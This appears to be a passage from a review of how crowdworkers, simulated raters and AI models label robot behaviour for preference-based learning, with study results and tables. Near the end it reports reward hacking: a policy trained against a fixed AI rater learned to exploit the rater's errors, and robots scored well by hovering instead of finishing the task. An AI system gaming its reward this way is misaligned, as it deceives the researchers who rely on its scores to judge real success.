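Paid crowdworkers also labelled two real-robot tasks. A wheeled TurtleBot learned to cross a furnished living room with 453 labels from 40 workers over eight hours. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl from one corner of a marked area to another with 200 labels from 22 workers over one hour. A single worker at Tufts gave as many ratings as those 22 workers combined. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations, and someone had to nudge the object out of a corner roughly every half hour.

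Both robots improved during training, which is the most direct evidence that paid non-experts can help a real arm learn without their labels becoming its reward. But some of the improvement came from demonstrations and practice, and measuring how much the workers added would require a comparison run without labels. Balsells and colleagues warn that letting a robot explore on its own can be dangerous, and a wrong label could send it back to a hazardous place.

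### Asking people for actions

Crowdworkers can also suggest what the robot should do next. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, November 2026) used these suggestions to get more out of each demonstration. A demonstration records only one action in each state, although others might have worked. If a mug stands between the gripper and the button, an expert may go round it on the right and leave no record that the left was also possible.

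CrowdMAPS shows people a 3D reconstruction of a moment from a real demonstration. They drag and rotate a virtual arm to where it should go next, and can preview the movement before submitting it. The program adds accepted suggestions to the original action and trains the policy to imitate all of them, without using a reward. A bad suggestion can do more direct harm than a wrong answer in HuGE, because the robot learns to copy it.

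For this reason, a researcher checked every submission. It had to match the instruction, be physically safe and plausible, and follow the strategy that the researcher had used in the demonstrations. The 47 participants came from university mailing lists and social media, and 37 of them had never used a robot arm. Their typical submission took 7 to 12 seconds in the four tasks for which the team recorded times. Acceptance varied widely between tasks:

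| Task | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|
| Inserting a pole into a hole | 98% |
| Pressing lights to switch them on | 94% |
| Sorting cubes by colour | 83% |
| Pouring nails from a cup | 66% |
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 51% |

People did well when they only had to position the arm above a visible target, a task similar to the reaching task at Tufts. The drawer task required many different positions and angles, and the researcher rejected almost half of the suggestions.

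Song and colleagues trained policies with one, two, five or ten actions per state and ran each policy 25 times on a real arm. The average success rate rose from 38.7% with one action to 74.2% with ten. In a version of the light task with only one light left to press, the policy trained on 80 demonstrations with one action per state succeeded in 10 of 25 runs, and the policy trained on 80 demonstrations with ten succeeded in 22.

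To test whether the extra actions helped only by adding variety, the team replaced people's suggestions with random variations on the expert's action, matched to the typical spread of the suggestions. Average success was only 43.3%, which suggests that people had contributed something random variation could not, such as the option of pressing a different light first.

The team also compared the crowd's suggestions with extra expert demonstrations, adding one or the other to a set of ordinary demonstrations. The CrowdMAPS data, which had ten actions per state, gave better results in all five tasks. In the full light task, for example, the arm switched on 70 of 100 lights with CrowdMAPS data, 54 with extra expert demonstrations and 29 with neither. The two additions used about the same amount of robot time, but CrowdMAPS needed about 1.5 times as much human time to reach the same performance,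 so it makes most sense when robots are scarcer than people.

The robot never carried out the suggested actions during data collection, so the recordings don't show what would have happened next. To limit the risk from these untested suggestions, training gives each one a quarter of the weight of the expert's own action when there are ten actions per state. The nine suggestions together still carry 69% of the weight for that state, so a mistake shared by several people could affect what the robot learns if the researcher missed it.

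The checks also restrict what the crowd can contribute. If the researcher always went round the mug on the right, a good suggestion to go left would fail the strategy check. Song and colleagues accept this because the robot has no recordings of what happens on an unfamiliar route. They suggest that experienced contributors or a learned model could take over some of the checking, and that with larger datasets the checks might accept any action that is safe and feasible and makes progress.

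## Can experts, simulated raters or AI models replace crowdworkers?

If a researcher has to check every suggestion from a crowd, as in CrowdMAPS, it may be simpler to replace the crowd. The ratings could come from an expert, a program that computes them from a known reward, or an AI model that watches the videos. Human experts have shown no clear advantage over crowdworkers on simple tasks. Simulated raters are useful for testing an algorithm, but they need a reward that someone has already written. The best AI models are now good at picking the best of several attempts, but they often miss when a robot undoes its own work.

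### What simulated raters leave out

Testing an algorithm with people is slow. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, needed 1 to 1.5 hours per participant to compare two learning methods on one simple balancing task. A simulated rater answers immediately and bases its answers on a known reward, so researchers can also use that reward to measure the robot's performance exactly.

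Perfect answers would make the test too easy. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore gave simulated raters some human faults, one at a time, and other researchers often reuse them:

| Simulated rater | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs more on close pairs |
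| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |

The short-sighted rater multiplies the reward of each move by 0.9 for every move that follows it. In a clip of 50 moves, the first move counts 0.6% as much as the last, and the final ten account for about 65% of the total weight. This is a reasonable imitation of the people who gave the tea-making robot high scores at the end even though it had dropped the cup at the start.

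Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on four tasks, including one in which a simulated arm pressed a button. Both methods learned fairly well from perfect raters and from raters who skipped some pairs of clips or called them ties, but they often did poorly with noisy or mistaken raters. For a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs worked better than perfect answers, perhaps because forcing a choice between two similar clips exaggerates the difference.

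B-Pref's simulated raters make simpler errors than real people do. Two people may both be right 90% of the time, but one errs at random while the other always mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp. Only the second would teach the robot to hover, and B-Pref doesn't simulate that kind of consistent error.

B-Pref's simulated raters also never become more lenient during a session or expect more of a better robot. The five dimensions defined by Huang and colleagues cover some of what B-Pref leaves out, such as strictness and delay, but not mistaken beliefs. B-Pref's simpler faults were still in use in July 2026, when Kim and colleagues tested their grouping method. They picked one of the five faults at random for each label, so no simulated rater had a mistaken habit of its own.

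When Kharyal and colleagues tested R4, the method that learns from the order of ratings, people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns, while the simulated raters sorted attempts by return alone. R4 still did only slightly worse with people's ratings than with simulated ones, which is reassuring, though most of those people had a background in computing.

### How often do researchers test on real people?

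Muslimani and Taylor also reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. They report that fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors. Their list contains 22 such studies, and nine of these (41%) included non-experts, or one in five of all the studies reviewed. None described its participants well enough for a reader to judge whom the results might apply to.

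"About half" is a safer reading than "fewer than half", because one paper appears twice in the list, once as tested on people and once as not, and RIME is listed as untested although its team asked five students to judge backflips. Muslimani and Taylor found the studies through web searches and citations of well-known papers, and left out unpublished preprints and all work on language models. None of this much changes the more important finding that tests with non-experts were rare. Even in Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment, 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI.

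### A crowd and a program judge the same clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared a crowd with a perfect simulated rater. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. In each of ten feedback rounds per task, people compared 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

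If each person independently made mistakes 14% of the time, the majority of 50 would almost never be wrong, so any gap between this crowd and the program should come mostly from real differences in judgement. A smaller crowd would probably do worse, and few projects could afford 50 answers per label.

The robot had learned nothing about the tasks before the first round, so the team could use the same clips for all three tasks and both kinds of rater. The table shows how often the labels matched and how well the robot did after brief training on each set of labels. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained for the same time on the programmed reward.

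| Task | Matching labels | Score with the crowd | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walking | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Running | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd's and the program's labels matched least often for running, yet the two running policies had the most similar scores. Ties partly explain this, because the crowd often called them and the program never did. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, both choose the same clip in 58, the crowd calls a tie in 32, and they choose opposite clips in 10. Only 58% of the labels match, but when the crowd picks a winner, it agrees with the program 85% of the time. A tie also gives the reward model accurate information if both clips are equally poor. Metcalf and colleagues think this is why the crowd's labels worked better at first.

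Two raters can disagree on most pairs of moves and still teach a robot the same policy. If a gripper above a button can make five moves, there are ten pairs to compare. Suppose both raters prefer pressing the button to each of the other four moves, so they agree on four pairs. If they rank those other four moves in opposite orders, they disagree on the remaining six pairs. Their labels match on only 40% of pairs, but a robot that takes the best move will press the button whichever rater it learns from.

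The running scores may also all be close to 1 because none of the robots could run yet. Running takes longer to learn than standing, so even the robot with the programmed reward may have made little progress after such brief training.

The crowd and the program remained about equally good teachers until the last round of feedback. During the training that followed it, the crowd's robots fell behind:

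| Task | Crowd | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walking | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Running | 0.53 | 0.60 |

This happened even though people agreed with one another more by the end. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target.

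The scoring also favours the program, because the same reward produced its labels and measured success. If people want something slightly different from what the reward measures, a robot that does what they want scores lower. The reward is also an imperfect measure of success. In one example, the robot that the crowd had taught to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground, yet the crowd's walking policies still averaged 0.80.

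Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not reliably help. After the first round, the 100 most agreed-upon pairs gave a score of 0.56 for walking, while 100 random pairs gave 0.87. For running, the agreed-upon pairs did slightly better. Discarding contested answers may remove the ties that made the crowd useful.

### Do experts give better labels?

GEAR learned its maze task whether the feedback came from experts or paid non-experts. But a method that tolerates wrong labels can succeed with both groups even if one labels less accurately. Comparing the two groups' labels is a more direct test of whether their accuracy differs.

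In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison as part of a large crowdsourcing project. They paid about 100 people with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips from simulated robots, video games and driving. The workers read a description of each task and studied five examples that the team had labelled and explained. The team also mixed in clips with expert labels, and discarded workers' labels if they were too inaccurate on those clips.

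The team tested these steps one by one on a driving task with a left turn. Five workers labelled clips with the description alone, then with the examples, and then with the filter as well. Their agreement with the experts rose with each step, reaching 98%. The filter guarantees part of that result, because it removes people who disagree with the experts. It would also pass on any mistaken belief the experts held. Still, the result suggests that experts can contribute more by writing examples and checking a sample than by labelling everything themselves.

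Yuan and colleagues then trained policies from recorded behaviour, using the crowd's labels, labels from a script, or a hand-written reward. The team calls the script's labels expert labels, but the script based them on the hand-written reward, not on a human expert's judgments. In the first three rows of the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert policy. The last row gives the share of successful drives.

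| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Script's labels | Crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The crowd's labels worked about as well as the script's for the robots and somewhat better for driving, where good behaviour means balancing speed, safety and traffic rules. They also worked better than the script's in each of five video games.

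Each result averages only three training runs, and the learning algorithm sometimes mattered far more than the labels. With a different algorithm, the robot hand scored 2.1 with the hand-written reward and about 42 with either set of labels. A policy that learns from good recordings can also do well despite a poor reward, which may have happened with the pen-turning hand. The comparison shows that a trained and filtered crowd can match a script, but it doesn't show how much experts would add, because no policy learned from human experts' labels.

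### AI models as raters

An AI model that processes images and text can compare clips without getting bored or needing a written reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested 27 such models on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Human annotators had marked, frame by frame, when the robot achieved or undid part of each task.

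The best AI raters were good at judging whole attempts. When several attempts at a task ended differently, the top raters, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Ranking attempts by score also helped filter for successes. For three of the raters, the top-scoring tenth of attempts contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

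They were much worse at detecting setbacks, such as a robot dropping an object or knocking over a shelf it had just filled. The table shows the share of setbacks that five raters detected and the share of their reported setbacks that were real. Robometer is a model built to judge robots, and the others are general-purpose.

| AI rater | Setbacks noticed | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
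| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two images | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown a whole sequence | 24% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, shown two images | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown two images | 33% | 26% |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness. The reported figures imply that about 90% of the changes in the videos were improvements, so always answering "progress" would be right about 90% of the time, more often than the most accurate AI rater, at 86.5%. Similarly, the rater in *DreamTrue* (2026) matched people's judgements of defects in robot videos 86% of the time. For defects in the robot's body, its accuracy was 97%, but it scored 69% on a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight.

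AI raters often give credit for a movement that looks right but involves the wrong object or stops too soon. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot that was supposed to put an onion into a pot left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. Four AI raters gave it 4, 5, 5 and 5 out of 5. In *RoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel. The last frame showed the monkey still held above the towel, but Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. A robot that learned from such scores could learn to hover, much like the simulated hand that fooled people in 2017. The same model also made the opposite error, giving only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

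Some AI raters' choices also depend heavily on the order of the images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model compared every pair of images in both orders. In four simulated robot-arm tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. A consistent rater would choose the second image half the time, because the image it prefers comes second in one of the two orders. If the model always picks a winner, an 80% rate means that it contradicts itself on at least 60% of pairs. It gets each of those pairs right in one order and wrong in the other, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%. Comparing each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers would remove most of this bias, but it takes twice as many queries.

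Another problem is that the camera can miss the decisive moment. Liang and colleagues included videos like this, and none of the raters had the option to report that they couldn't tell. Even when the camera showed nothing of the task, most raters that compared pairs of images reported progress. Models can abstain if the question allows it, and *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often do so when clips are hard to tell apart.

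Policies can nevertheless learn well from AI ratings. SPEAR selects pairs that the AI model can probably tell apart. Its policies succeeded 88.9% of the time on average in robot-arm tasks, 23.3 percentage points more than the alternatives. It also taught a real two-armed robot three tasks. However, training begins with separate guidance generated by the AI model, so the comparisons alone didn't produce these results.

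A policy trained against an AI rater for long enough may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed AI rater raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. Having the AI rater choose the best of ten finished attempts is safer, because the robot cannot adapt to the rater.

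One way to limit the harm is to pay the robot only for changes in the AI model's estimate of how good a state is. If Φ is that estimate and γ the discount factor, each move earns a bonus on top of the task's own reward:

bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

If the estimates are never negative, the robot gains nothing from the bonuses by moving its gripper away from the button and back, so the bonuses don't encourage it to repeat the loop. In the image-order study, which used this formula, robots did no worse than with the task's reward alone, even when the AI model's labels were close to guesses. But the method needs a task reward, which crowdworkers' ratings are often meant to replace.

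*Position* (2026) reports that descriptions and videos of failed attempts also made one AI rater about 8% more accurate at predicting people's preferences in simple cases.

### Is the crowdworker still a person?

If an AI model can rate robot videos, a crowdworker can use one to do the job. The researcher would then pay for a person's judgement but get the model's mistakes. Workers' mistakes would also no longer be independent. If ten workers used the same model, they might all make the same mistake, such as approving of the egg on the pot, and a majority vote would make the wrong label look certain.

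The usual checks are better at catching careless people than AI-generated answers. The Tufts team required workers to have a good approval record, GEAR included four questions with known answers, and Yuan and colleagues compared workers' labels with experts'. Such checks can reveal wrong answers, but they can't show whether a right answer came from a person or an AI model.

GEAR's four-question test allowed one wrong answer. Someone who picked between the two pictures at random would pass 31% of the time, while an AI model that was right on 90% of such questions would pass 95% of the time. With twelve questions and two allowed mistakes, the guesser would pass only 2% of the time and the AI model 89%. A longer test would therefore remove more guessers but still pass most AI models this accurate.

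Repeated clips have the same limitation. A model that gives the same answer every time would have perfect self-agreement and look like an unusually careful worker. Questions that target known AI mistakes might work better. For example, workers could be shown a clip of the wrong object in the right place, or the same pair again in the opposite order. But people sometimes make these mistakes too, and the questions would become less useful as AI models improve.

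Watching people answer in person, as Muslimani and Taylor did, avoids the problem but gives up the speed and low cost that made crowdworkers attractive.
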